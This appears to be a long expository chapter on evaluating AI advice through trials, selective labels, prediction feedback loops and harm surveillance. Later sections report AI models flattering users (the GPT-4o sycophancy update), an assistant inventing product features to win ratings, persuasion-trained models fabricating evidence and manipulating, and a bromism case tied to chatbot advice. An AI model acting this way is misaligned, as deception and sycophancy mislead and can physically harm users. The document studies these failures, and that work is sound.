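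Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to measure whether advice improves decisions such as a judge's choice between release and cash bail. Their method works best with a trial that randomly decides, case by case, whether the judge sees the recommendation. It can also use ordinary records, but only by assuming that the recorded facts about each case account for any relevant differences between cases with and without a recommendation. The method counts false negatives, where someone is released and then commits misconduct, and false positives, where a judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have behaved well if released. The court can observe only the false negatives.

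Random assignment solves half of this problem. The share of people who would behave well if released should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of them is either correctly released or wrongly given cash bail, so if correct releases rise by a certain number, false positives must fall by the same number. Take an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Without advice | With advice |
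|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 600 | 620 |
| Released, misconduct | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |

The advice prevented 10 false negatives and, because correct releases rose by 20, it also prevented 20 false positives. Wrong decisions therefore fell by 30 per 1,000, although nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have behaved well. A court that considers one kind of mistake worse than the other can weight them:

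change in loss = change in false negatives + w × change in false positives

Here w is the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative. With w = 0.5, the loss falls by 20 per 1,000.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring system recommended either cash bail or release. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly reduce wrong decisions. The system's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have produced more false positives. The data were interim, so the final results may differ. An ordinary trial could have measured the effects on the judge's decisions and on misconduct separately, but Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that those two results are difficult to combine into an assessment of the quality of the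 decisions.

The method assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision and that one case doesn't influence the next. It also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved after a simple release, even if they would have misbehaved on bail too. In the server example, a restart would count as correct whenever the server wouldn't have recovered by itself, even if the restart didn't help. The method works with yes-or-no decisions, so it isn't obvious how to apply it when an engineer sets a limit of 300 instead of 400.

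### When the company cannot withhold the advice

A company may be unwilling to hide advice during an outage, or a hospital may consider it unethical to switch off a warning that doctors already rely on. There are still ways to make a fair comparison, but each needs more data or stronger assumptions.

A staggered rollout gives everyone the assistant eventually, but in a random order. If ten teams receive it one at a time over ten months, the company can compare the teams that have it with those still waiting in the same month. This separates the assistant's effect from a general improvement over time. If every team started together, as Zara's managers did with their new screen, the company could only compare results from before and after.

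Wang and Baiocchi propose a fuller version, in which some people always have the advice, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. People who have just gained the advice show its immediate effect, and comparing them with long-term users shows how habit changes that effect. People who have just lost it show whether it taught them something or weakened their skills. In Penda's earlier study, the share of visits in which the tool's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, which suggests they were learning to avoid mistakes. The full design withholds the advice from some people, but a company could use only the staggered starts.

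If everyone already has the product, the company can randomly vary how it presents the advice. Suppose every engineer sees the recommendation, but a random half also get a reminder after five minutes. If the reminder raises the share who take the action from 50% to 70%, and the share of resolved incidents from 68% to 70%, the effect of the action is 2 ÷ 0.20, or 10 percentage points. This estimate applies only to engineers who acted because of the reminder. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference would also take about 8,400 incidents in each group, compared with about 1,400 for the 5-point difference in the original example.

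Changing the wording is riskier than adding a reminder. A clearer explanation might improve the outcome in two ways, by persuading more engineers to raise the limit and by helping them do it correctly. For advice that isn't urgent, the company could vary the timing instead. For example, it could send the recommendation about slow reports to some teams this week and to others next week, and compare how many reports fail in the meantime.

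If the company can't randomise anything, it can compare cases where engineers followed the advice with similar cases where they didn't. It could match incidents by type of fault, server load and the engineer's experience. This approach failed in the Coronary Drug Project in 1980, but Murray and Hernán later had more success with it. They had 39 facts about each man at the start of the trial and updated most of them at visits every four months. They gave more weight to men whose adherence was unusual for their state of health. For example, if only one in four men with a certain illness kept taking the placebo, each one who did would count as roughly four.

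In their first analysis, this cut the gap in five-year survival between men who took the placebo faithfully and those who didn't from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5. A later analysis with a better method cut it from 9.6 points to almost nothing, although the true gap could plausibly have been as large as 12 or 13 points in either direction. Removing most of the gap is encouraging, because taking a placebo presumably has no effect on survival. But few companies know as much about an incident as these researchers knew about their patients.

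The company can run a similar check on its own data by looking at whether the engineers who now follow the assistant's advice were already resolving more incidents than other engineers before the assistant existed. If they were, and matching doesn't remove that difference, the company shouldn't trust the same matching to estimate the advice's effect.

### Judging a single case

A trial shows what advice does on average, but the manager who has to explain an outage wants to know about one piece of advice. In the worked example, engineers who followed the advice only because they saw it resolved 78% of their incidents, and would have resolved 68% without it. Pick one of those successes at random. The chance that it happened because of the advice is at least 13%, since 10 ÷ 78 is about 0.13. It could be as high as 41%, because the action may also have made some incidents worse, and each of those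 would have cancelled out a success. The trial alone can't narrow this range, so a reviewer needs evidence from the case itself:

| What the reviewer needs | In the orders database case |
|---|---|
| The exact advice, and evidence that someone saw it | The chat recommending a limit of 400 and a restart |
| What the person did, and when | An audit log showing the limit rise from 200 to 300 |
| What they would have done without the advice | The engineer's own account, and how they handled earlier incidents |
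| How the action could have led to the outcome | Memory use and the number of open connections before the outage |
| Other possible causes | The nightly report's start date and memory use |
| What the alternatives would have led to | Tests on a copy of the server |

The reviewer could first check how many connections the server had open. If it never had more than 200 open after the change, the higher limit almost certainly didn't cause the outage. If it had 290 open when it failed, the reviewer could reproduce the load on a copy of the server, with the limit at 200 and at 300, and with and without the nightly report. If the copy runs out of memory only with both the higher limit and the report, removing either would have prevented the outage.

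Even if the higher limit contributed to the outage, the advice did not if the engineer had already planned to raise the limit to 300. If they would otherwise have left it at 200, the advice did contribute, but without it the database would have kept refusing orders. The reviewer therefore has to say what they are comparing the advice with. The advice may have helped overall compared with doing nothing, despite the outage, but it may have done harm compared with advice to check the available memory before changing the limit.

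In Penda's earlier study, staff reviewed 12 safety reports and asked whether the tool had contributed to harm, failed to prevent it, or could have prevented it if the clinician had seen and followed the alert. They found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One report concerned an infant who died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had ignored the advice or never seen it, because the alerts didn't always appear and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them.

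The reviewer's judgement can also be unreliable, especially when they already know the case ended badly. In the later trial, two doctors independently assessed each possible treatment failure without knowing whether the clinician had the tool, and a third decided if they couldn't agree. Someone judging whether advice caused an outcome has to read the advice eventually, but they could first write down what went wrong and what a competent person would have done.

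## Evaluating and training a model when most outcomes are missing

Suppose an assistant has made 1,000 recommendations, and its developer has learned the outcomes of 300. Of those, 270 (90%) went well. If the other 700 all went badly, the true success rate is 27%. If they all went well, it is 97%. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. With 10,000 recommendations and 3,000 known outcomes, 90% of them good, it would still be 27% to 97%.

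The developer can narrow the range by picking 100 of the missing 700 at random and putting real effort into finding out what happened in each case. If 60 of the 100 went well, about 420 of the 700 probably did too:

(270 + 0.60 × 700) ÷ 1,000 = 0.69

The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 63% and 75%. Halving the margin would take about 280 follow-ups.

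This kind of audit can also have missing outcomes. If the developer reaches only 80 of the 100 people, and 48 of them had a good outcome, the true rate could be anywhere from 61% to 75%, even before allowing for sampling error. Reaching only half of a sample of 200 would widen that range to 48% to 83%. It is better to choose fewer cases and follow up on nearly all of them.

### Why the known outcomes mislead

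The success rate was 90% in the known cases and 60% in the audited ones, so whether an outcome was known was related to whether it was a success. This is called the selective labels problem. People may have reported back mainly when they were pleased, or the developer may have had logs only from its best-organised customers.

As with cash bail, the decision can determine whether anyone learns the outcome. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which someone considers a machine's advice before deciding whether to act, such as a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only if the biopsy is taken. Even a perfectly rational doctor may never learn how accurate the machine is, and may overrule it indefinitely.

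Delays can also make a new version of an assistant look safer than it is. Suppose two versions each lead to problems in 10% of cases, with half of the problems appearing within a week and the rest over the following month. A developer who compares five-week-old advice from the first version with week-old advice from the second will see problem rates of 10% and 5%, and conclude that the new version is twice as safe. Counting only first-week problems for both versions makes the comparison fair, but it would miss a version that replaced early problems with late ones.

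### Warnings that erase their own evidence

A useful warning can prevent the event it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review, gives the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff arrange follow-up care for a high-risk patient, the patient stays well, and the prediction looks wrong. The review calls this an outcome feedback loop when the altered outcome is then used to train the next model.

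In a hypothetical hospital, a model warns clinicians about 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of the 100 would deteriorate, as would 30 of the other 900. Clinicians act on the warnings and prevent 30 of the 50 from deteriorating.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among patients with a warning | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Deteriorations among other patients | 30 of 900 | 30 of 900 |
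| Share of warnings that look correct | 50% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorations with a warning | 63% | 40% |

A model can look less accurate when clinicians respond well to its warnings. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations where the model's real accuracy never changed. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the share of bad outcomes that the model seemed to catch was off by about 40% of its true value, and the share of warnings that seemed correct by about 65%. A hospital that relied on these figures might abandon a model that was helping patients.

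Ansari and colleagues also derive a correction. In the invented hospital, the model reduced deteriorations by 30 per 1,000 patients, an effect of −0.03, and it gave warnings about 10% of patients:

true share correct = observed share − effect of the model ÷ share of patients with a warning

= 0.20 − (−0.03) ÷ 0.10 = 0.50

To find the −0.03, the hospital must estimate how well the treatment works and how treatment rates have changed since the model arrived. In the simulations, the correction produced values close to the true ones. But it assumes that the hospital has accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can verify. If the hospital thought the warnings had saved 15 patients instead of 30, it would calculate that 35% of warnings were correct. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient.

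The hospital could avoid these assumptions by hiding the warnings for a few randomly chosen patients, but this becomes hard to defend once clinicians rely on the warnings. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) offers an alternative for models that trigger treatment above a certain risk. Patients just above the threshold are much like those just below it, so comparing their outcomes shows the effect of assigning the treatment. The comparison fails if clinicians can adjust the data to push a patient over the threshold, and it reveals little about patients far from the threshold.

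Predictions can also make themselves come true. If a model predicts that a patient will die whatever doctors do, they may withhold treatment, and the patient's death will then count as a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out mathematically which models can do harm in this way while remaining accurate. It also finds that when a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, this may be a sign that it is helping. Accuracy after release is therefore a poor guide to benefit, whether it holds steady or falls. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that accuracy on old data doesn't measure benefit either, because data from before the model existed contain no information about how acting on its warnings would change anyone's outcome.

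### Retraining on altered outcomes

The damage gets worse if the invented hospital trains a new model on its records. The new model would estimate a 20% risk of deterioration for patients with those symptoms, when the risk is that low only because clinicians treat them. It might then stop giving warnings, and if clinicians stopped treating these patients, the risk would return to 50%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) gives a mathematical example in which retraining without accounting for treatment makes a better model appear worse than the one it replaced.

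Scotland's health service has faced this problem nationally. Since 2006 it has used a score called SPARRA to predict who will need emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors can look up their patients' scores and plan care for those at high risk. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, which was built from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Doctors could already see the third version's scores during that period.

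The 50,000 people whom the new version ranked as highest-risk included about 4,000 more who had an admission than the 50,000 whom the old version ranked highest. The new version is probably better, since it uses more powerful methods, but some of the gap could have arisen because doctors prevented admissions among the people the old version identified. Liley and colleagues describe updating such scores safely as an open challenge.

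Retraining is safer when nobody acts on the predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on six years of past emergency department data, so its predictions couldn't have changed anyone's care. Retraining it every three or six months raised its AUROC from 0.875 to about 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who was admitted than to one who wasn't. Developers can't assume that retraining will bring the same gain when users act on the model's advice.

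### Weighting, auditing and predicting the missing outcomes

For the 1,000 recommendations, the developer could try weighting before paying for an audit. Suppose half of them concerned routine problems and half difficult ones. The developer knows the outcomes of 250 routine cases, of which 240 went well (96%), and 50 difficult ones, of which 30 went well (60%). Difficult cases are half of all the advice but only a sixth of the known outcomes. Giving each type its proper weight produces:

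0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.78

The weighted figure is closer to the audit's 69% than the original 90% was, but it is still too high. Weighting corrects only for differences the developer has recorded, such as difficulty, and people with difficult problems report back more often when the advice worked.

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, combines an audit with an AI model that predicts the missing outcomes. In this example, the model predicts from all 700 advice records that 67% went well. It also predicted 66 successes among the 100 audited cases, where the audit found 60. The developer therefore lowers the 67% by 6 points to 61%, which gives an overall success rate of 70%. If the model was wrong about only 10 of the audited cases (eight failures it predicted as successes and two successes it predicted as failures), the margin of error shrinks from about 6 points to 4.

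The audit keeps the estimate unbiased even when the model is biased, provided that nobody trained the model on the audited outcomes. But poor guesses make the estimate noisier. If the model had been wrong about 20 failures and 10 successes, the basic version of the method would have had a margin of nearly 7 points, wider than the margin from the audit alone.

| Method | Estimated success rate | Main weakness |
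|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 90% | Ignores why the others are missing |
| Best and worst cases | 27% to 97% | Often too wide to use |
| Weighting | 78% | Misses causes that nobody recorded |
| Random audit | 69%, give or take 6 points | Expensive, and some people can't be reached |
| Audit plus predictions | 70%, give or take 4 points | Needs an audit and a reasonably accurate model |

None of these methods can recover an outcome that a warning prevented, so a perfect audit of the invented hospital would still find 20 deteriorations among the 100 patients with warnings.

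Known outcomes are also scarce, and using some to train a model leaves fewer to evaluate it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) simulated a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using 40% of incoming cases to retrain it and 60% to monitor it. Retraining raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.63 after the pandemic changed the mix of patients, but splitting the data delayed the start of monitoring.

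### Training on a log without actions

Many developers have a log of what their assistant recommended and some information about what followed, but no record of what people did. A model trained on this log learns how good it is to give a piece of advice, which depends on how good the recommended action is and how many people take it.

Suppose an assistant can recommend either of two fixes for a slow server. The first works 90% of the time, but only 30% of engineers try it when it is recommended. The second works 70% of the time, and 80% try it. Engineers who ignore the advice fix the server half the time.

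- Recommending the first: 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 50% = 62%
- Recommending the second: 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 50% = 66%

The model will learn to recommend the second fix. That is the right choice for these engineers, but the developer can't tell from the log that the first fix is better, or that they should find out why people avoid it. If a clearer explanation persuaded 60% of engineers to try the first fix, recommending it would succeed 74% of the time.

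Modified advice causes a worse error. Without the action record in the orders database case, the outage would count against a limit of 400 connections that nobody tried.

### Which choice should get the credit?

Once the developer records people's actions, it has to decide whether to credit an outcome to the advice or to what the person did. Della Penna and colleagues studied this choice for bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options and learn from the results. They compared crediting the advice, crediting the action, and using only the cases where the two agree.

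An algorithm can learn faster if outcomes are credited to the action a person took rather than to the advice they received. If a treatment works equally well for everyone but few people follow the advice, outcomes credited to the advice are weak evidence about the treatment. People may also have information the algorithm lacks, such as which treatments suit them, and their actions then reflect that information.

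But crediting the action can also teach the algorithm to recommend something harmful, as in the earlier example of rich and poor patients. In a simulation of it, the treatment lowered the chance of a good outcome from 100% to 75% for the rich half, who always took it, and from 50% to 25% for the poor half, who took it only when advised. If the algorithm had so far recommended the treatment to a random half of patients, it would have seen these success rates:

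| Outcome credited to | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The advice | 50% | 62.5% |
| The action | 58% | 50% |
| Cases where both agree | 50% | 50% |

Only the first rule shows that the treatment is harmful. It is also the only one of the three with a mathematical guarantee that, over time, the algorithm will do nearly as well as if it had always given the single best piece of advice.

Della Penna and colleagues therefore designed algorithms that use information about actions without depending on it. One algorithm runs a separate learner for each of the three rules, and a fourth learner learns which to follow. Another starts with a standard method that attributes outcomes to the advice, and uses the first algorithm only while the standard method is still uncertain.

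They tested both algorithms on data from the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin, the blood thinner heparin, both and neither. The data covered compliance and survival after 14 days for 19,422 patients. In simulated trials of 10,000 patients, the two algorithms saved 9.2 and 8.9 more lives than assigning treatments at random, compared with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored compliance. The improvement is about one life per 10,000 patients, and the margins of error overlap. Simply crediting the action did better here, but nobody could have known in advance that it would be safe. The data didn't always show what non-compliant patients had taken, so the simulation assumed, for instance, that patients who were told to avoid aspirin and didn't comply had taken it.

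### When the best decision is bad advice

Because following only part of a plan can be worse than ignoring it, even a developer who knows exactly which actions work best may do harm by recommending them. Take a two-step plan that is worth 100 if someone completes it and nothing if they stop halfway, while their usual practice is worth 80. If they follow each step with probability θ, recommending the plan is worth:

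100θ² + 80(1 − θ)

At θ = 0.9 this comes to 89, so the plan is good advice. At θ = 0.7 it comes to 73, and the person would have been better off if the assistant had recommended their usual practice. The break-even point is θ = 0.8.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculated how much worse results could be when advice assumes full compliance, using a standard problem about when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. If staff followed at least 88% of the advice, the advice that was best under full compliance was still the best to give. At lower rates, it could produce results up to 13.34% worse than advice designed for the staff's actual behaviour. That loss was for staff who never repaired the machine unless told to. When their habit was to repair it only after it broke, the largest loss was about 4%.

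When each decision stands alone, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients, partial adherence reduces the benefit of advice but doesn't change which advice is best. A chatbot that answers a single question about a headache can recommend the best action, but one that guides someone through six months of debt repayments may need to recommend a plan that still works if they skip a step.

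To plan this way, the assistant needs an estimate of how often people follow its advice. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) estimates this by updating the share of followed recommendations after each decision. The algorithm requires data on both what the person did and what they would normally have done. It also assumes that people always either follow the recommendation or do what they normally would, so the model doesn't cover an engineer who chooses 300 when the advice is 400 and the usual setting is 200.

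In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let the adherence rate vary with the situation and the advice. Their algorithm starts by assuming that people follow all advice, and lowers its estimates when they don't. The developer sets a penalty for each piece of advice, and the algorithm gives advice only when doing so is better than leaving the person alone from then on by at least that penalty. This spares experts from pointless interruptions, but the algorithm may also stop advising people who perform badly and rarely follow advice, which would be a poor result in a hospital.

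Both approaches treat people's habits as fixed, but trials have found that people's reliance on advice changes with experience. An adherence rate measured in an assistant's first month could therefore be wrong by the sixth month.

### Training on approval

Because outcomes are hard to collect, developers often train on proxy signals such as a thumbs-up. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

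According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That was an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

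The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add such tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. These changes should help detect flattery, but none of them involves finding out what happened to people who acted on the model's answers.

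Training a model too hard on a proxy can worsen the outcome the proxy stands for. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot, which its developers trained with reward models that predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model for user conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a randomised test with real users, the measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. The developers then treated any score above 65% as a warning sign. They could catch the error because they measured engagement directly within a week. A developer who wants people to sleep better or choose the right pension has no such measure.

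It may not take much distorted feedback to cause harm. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) trained models on simulated user feedback and found that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, became substantially less honest when nearly 40% of the feedback was biased.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people give better feedback after seeing the result of the advice. It used results simulated by a language model, because waiting for real ones would be slow and could expose people to harm.

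They built a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. In ordinary training, a simulated customer talked to the assistant, chose a product and rated the service immediately. In the alternative, the customer learned whether the product met their needs before rating the service. The customer's real benefit was scored as −1 for a product that didn't meet their needs and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

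During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but real benefit fell below zero. One assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none had it.

The researchers then had 200 people use assistants trained in the two ways:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
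|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have found the two assistants equally good.

Hindsight helps because the assistant can no longer earn a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. The program that simulates the result isn't given the assistant's sales talk, so a false claim about 8K resolution can't change whether the television has it. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation contains errors, since the assistant's words don't influence those errors.

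The assistant may still learn something false from an error it can't influence. The shopping simulation could check a list of features, but simulating what happens when someone stops taking a medicine requires knowing what the medicine does to that person, which is often the missing information. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when events unfold over many stages.

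Later work shows that training a simulator can also make it less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a model that predicted the results of a robot's actions fairly well, then trained it further on a truthful judge's comparisons between outcomes. The training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given situation. The model then overestimated the danger, so the robot held back from safe actions. Adjusting the threshold for acting fixed this, but the adjustment required the real outcome data that the comparisons were supposed to replace.

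Real failures are a better source of hindsight where a developer can record them. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trains a small model to advise an AI agent before it begins a task. Researchers analyse the agent's failures, a teacher model writes the advice that would have helped most, and the small model learns to give that advice. The method works because the agent is software and its failures are recorded. To use it for advice that people carry out, a developer would first need records of what those people did and what happened.

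### Rewarding a model when people follow its advice

A developer might reward a model whenever someone follows its advice, because adherence is usually easier to observe than outcomes. One objection is that this trains the model to persuade people, whether or not the advice is good.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection. The researchers used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor and tried to convince a larger model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims it had invented. The prosecutor's reward came almost entirely from the change in the juror's belief.

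With a sceptical juror, training raised the average change in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The number of different manipulative or deceptive tactics per trial rose by more than 25%. The same behaviour also appeared in tasks outside the training, including one where the model played a nutritionist advising a patient.

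Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from lies. The models became worse at recognising claims they had invented, so some of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than deliberate deception. The juror was an AI model, so people might react differently, and the same model identified the tactics. Changing a belief is also not the same as getting someone to act. Still, a reward for adherence would have the same flaw, because it would treat a sound reason and an invented one equally.

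The usual reply is to reward good outcomes instead. This removes the incentive to persuade people to do something harmful, at least where the developer can see the harm. But if the developer knows only the outcomes that people choose to report, the model can get more reward by giving advice whose failures go unreported. If the developer rewards every good outcome equally, the model is also rewarded when a problem would have gone away without its advice. A model that warns people about rare dangers may get no reward, because the people who listen have nothing to report.

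A model rewarded for outcomes still has an incentive to deceive people for their own good. If an action raises the chance of fixing a server by 10 percentage points, persuading more engineers to take it, say 90% rather than 60%, raises the overall success rate by 3 points. The model earns the same reward whether it persuaded them with a clear explanation or an invented statistic.

A developer therefore needs a separate penalty for deception, even with perfect outcome data. In the courtroom experiments, the best balance between persuasion and honesty came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the models to detect invented claims didn't reliably make them more honest. Wei and colleagues found no way to avoid the trade-off entirely.

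The developer can still use adherence data to match outcomes to actions and to estimate how many people will drop out of a plan at each step, without rewarding the model for adherence. It should also keep some randomly audited outcomes out of training, so that it can test the finished model on results that weren't available to exploit during training. With 100 audits per version, as in the first example, two versions would need to differ by about 9 percentage points before the developer could confidently tell which was better.

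## Detecting and reporting harm

If one recommendation in 10,000 leads to serious harm, a random audit of 100 cases has about a 1% chance of finding an example. Serious harm may also appear months after the advice, when the person may be too ill to return to the chat. A doctor, employer or relative will often notice it first, and may not know that an AI was involved. A developer therefore needs a separate channel for reporting harm, open to people who have never used its product.

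### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he didn't report taking any medicines or supplements. A blood test showed far too much chloride, but high levels of bromide can cause a falsely high chloride reading on the test the hospital used. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors decided that bromide poisoning was the most likely cause. Within a day of his admission the man was hallucinating and had tried to escape, so the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

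The patient could explain what had happened only once he began to recover. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. The bromide in his blood reached 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

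Blood tests could identify the bromide, but the doctors learned about ChatGPT only because the man told them. They never obtained the conversation, though they worked out from the dates that he had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They then asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, and its answer included bromide. The answer also had a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

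Their test makes the man's account more believable, but it can't show what he read. Eichenberger and colleagues think ChatGPT's answer was probably about a substitute for another purpose, such as cleaning. If he had asked about food, the advice was dangerous. If he had asked a general chemistry question, the fault may have been the lack of a follow-up question about how he planned to use the answer. OpenAI would need the conversation to know which problem to fix.

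When a reporter asked OpenAI about the case in 2025, a spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Under those terms, OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* adds that OpenAI said its safety teams were working to reduce risks and to train its products to suggest seeking professional advice.

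Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, have also described a patient who developed psychosis while using a chatbot (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025). The news media were already reporting this possible harm. The doctors note that it is unclear how often such cases are new illnesses and how often they are existing ones that got worse. Neither a single case nor a chat log that begins after the person became ill can settle this.

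### Voluntary reports

Drug safety agencies have collected voluntary reports from doctors and patients for decades, and studies have measured how many side effects these reports miss. Researchers usually search medical records intensively for side effects, then count how many anyone had reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects had gone unreported. Reporting of faulty medical devices may have been even worse. In 1986 GAO found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

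If 94% of cases go unreported, ten reports represent about 167 cases. But in the middle half of the studies Hazell and Shakir reviewed, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so ten reports could represent anywhere from 56 to 500 cases. A chatbot developer's estimate could be even less accurate, because a doctor who suspects a drug can usually find its name in the patient's notes, while few doctors would think to ask about a chatbot.

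Reports can still reveal a problem when nobody knows how many people were exposed to it. Drug regulators look for a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose a chatbot developer has 5,000 reports of harm. Of the 100 that concern advice about replacing an ingredient, 8 mention poisoning. Of the other 4,900, 49 do. The proportional reporting ratio is:

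(8 ÷ 100) ÷ (49 ÷ 4,900) = 8

In this example, poisoning is eight times as common in reports about ingredient advice as in the rest. The example would meet the criteria for investigation that staff at Britain's medicines regulator proposed in 2001, which require at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test that suggests chance is an unlikely explanation.

A ratio of 8 doesn't mean that ingredient advice is eight times as dangerous, because the calculation compares reports with one another, not with the number of people who received advice. News coverage of the bromide case could raise the ratio by prompting more people to report poisonings. The method also requires someone to sort the reports into useful categories, which is easy for drugs because they have names. A developer that files every complaint under "health" would miss this pattern.

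One report can be enough to start a search. After the bromide case, a developer could look through the conversations it still has, find other people who asked about replacing salt, and warn them.

### What zero cases can show

A developer can also follow up a random sample of users, which gives it a known number of people to divide by. Suppose it follows up 500 cases and finds no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is:

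(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.006

Finding no harm in 500 cases is therefore compatible with a rate as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 cases in a million. This limit comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the developer would have to follow up 30,000 cases and find no harm. One case of harm in 500 would raise the limit to about 0.95%.

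The calculation assumes that the follow-up detects every case of harm. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 1.2%. Follow-up can also miss harm if it happens too early. The man took bromide for three months before he went to hospital, so he might have reported being satisfied on a questionnaire two weeks after the conversation.

The developer could learn more from the same 500 follow-ups by choosing them from riskier conversations. Suppose 20,000 of its million conversations concern substances that people plan to swallow. If it follows up 500 of these and finds no harm, there are probably no more than about 120 cases of harm among the 20,000. It would learn nothing about the other 980,000 conversations, so it should also follow up a smaller random sample of those.

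### Searching outside records

Hospital and insurance records can reveal harm that nobody reported. The FDA's Sentinel system searches such records for medical problems among people who received a particular drug. It can calculate how often those problems occur because the records show who received the drug.

Records of harm usually don't show whether AI advice was involved. An insurance claim can show that a hospital treated someone for poisoning, but not that the patient had asked a chatbot about salt. Eichenberger and colleagues recommend that clinicians consider AI when they ask patients where they get health information. If hospitals recorded the answer in a standard field, researchers could search for it, as a company can with outage tickets that have a field for AI advice. Patients would still have to remember the advice and be willing to mention it.

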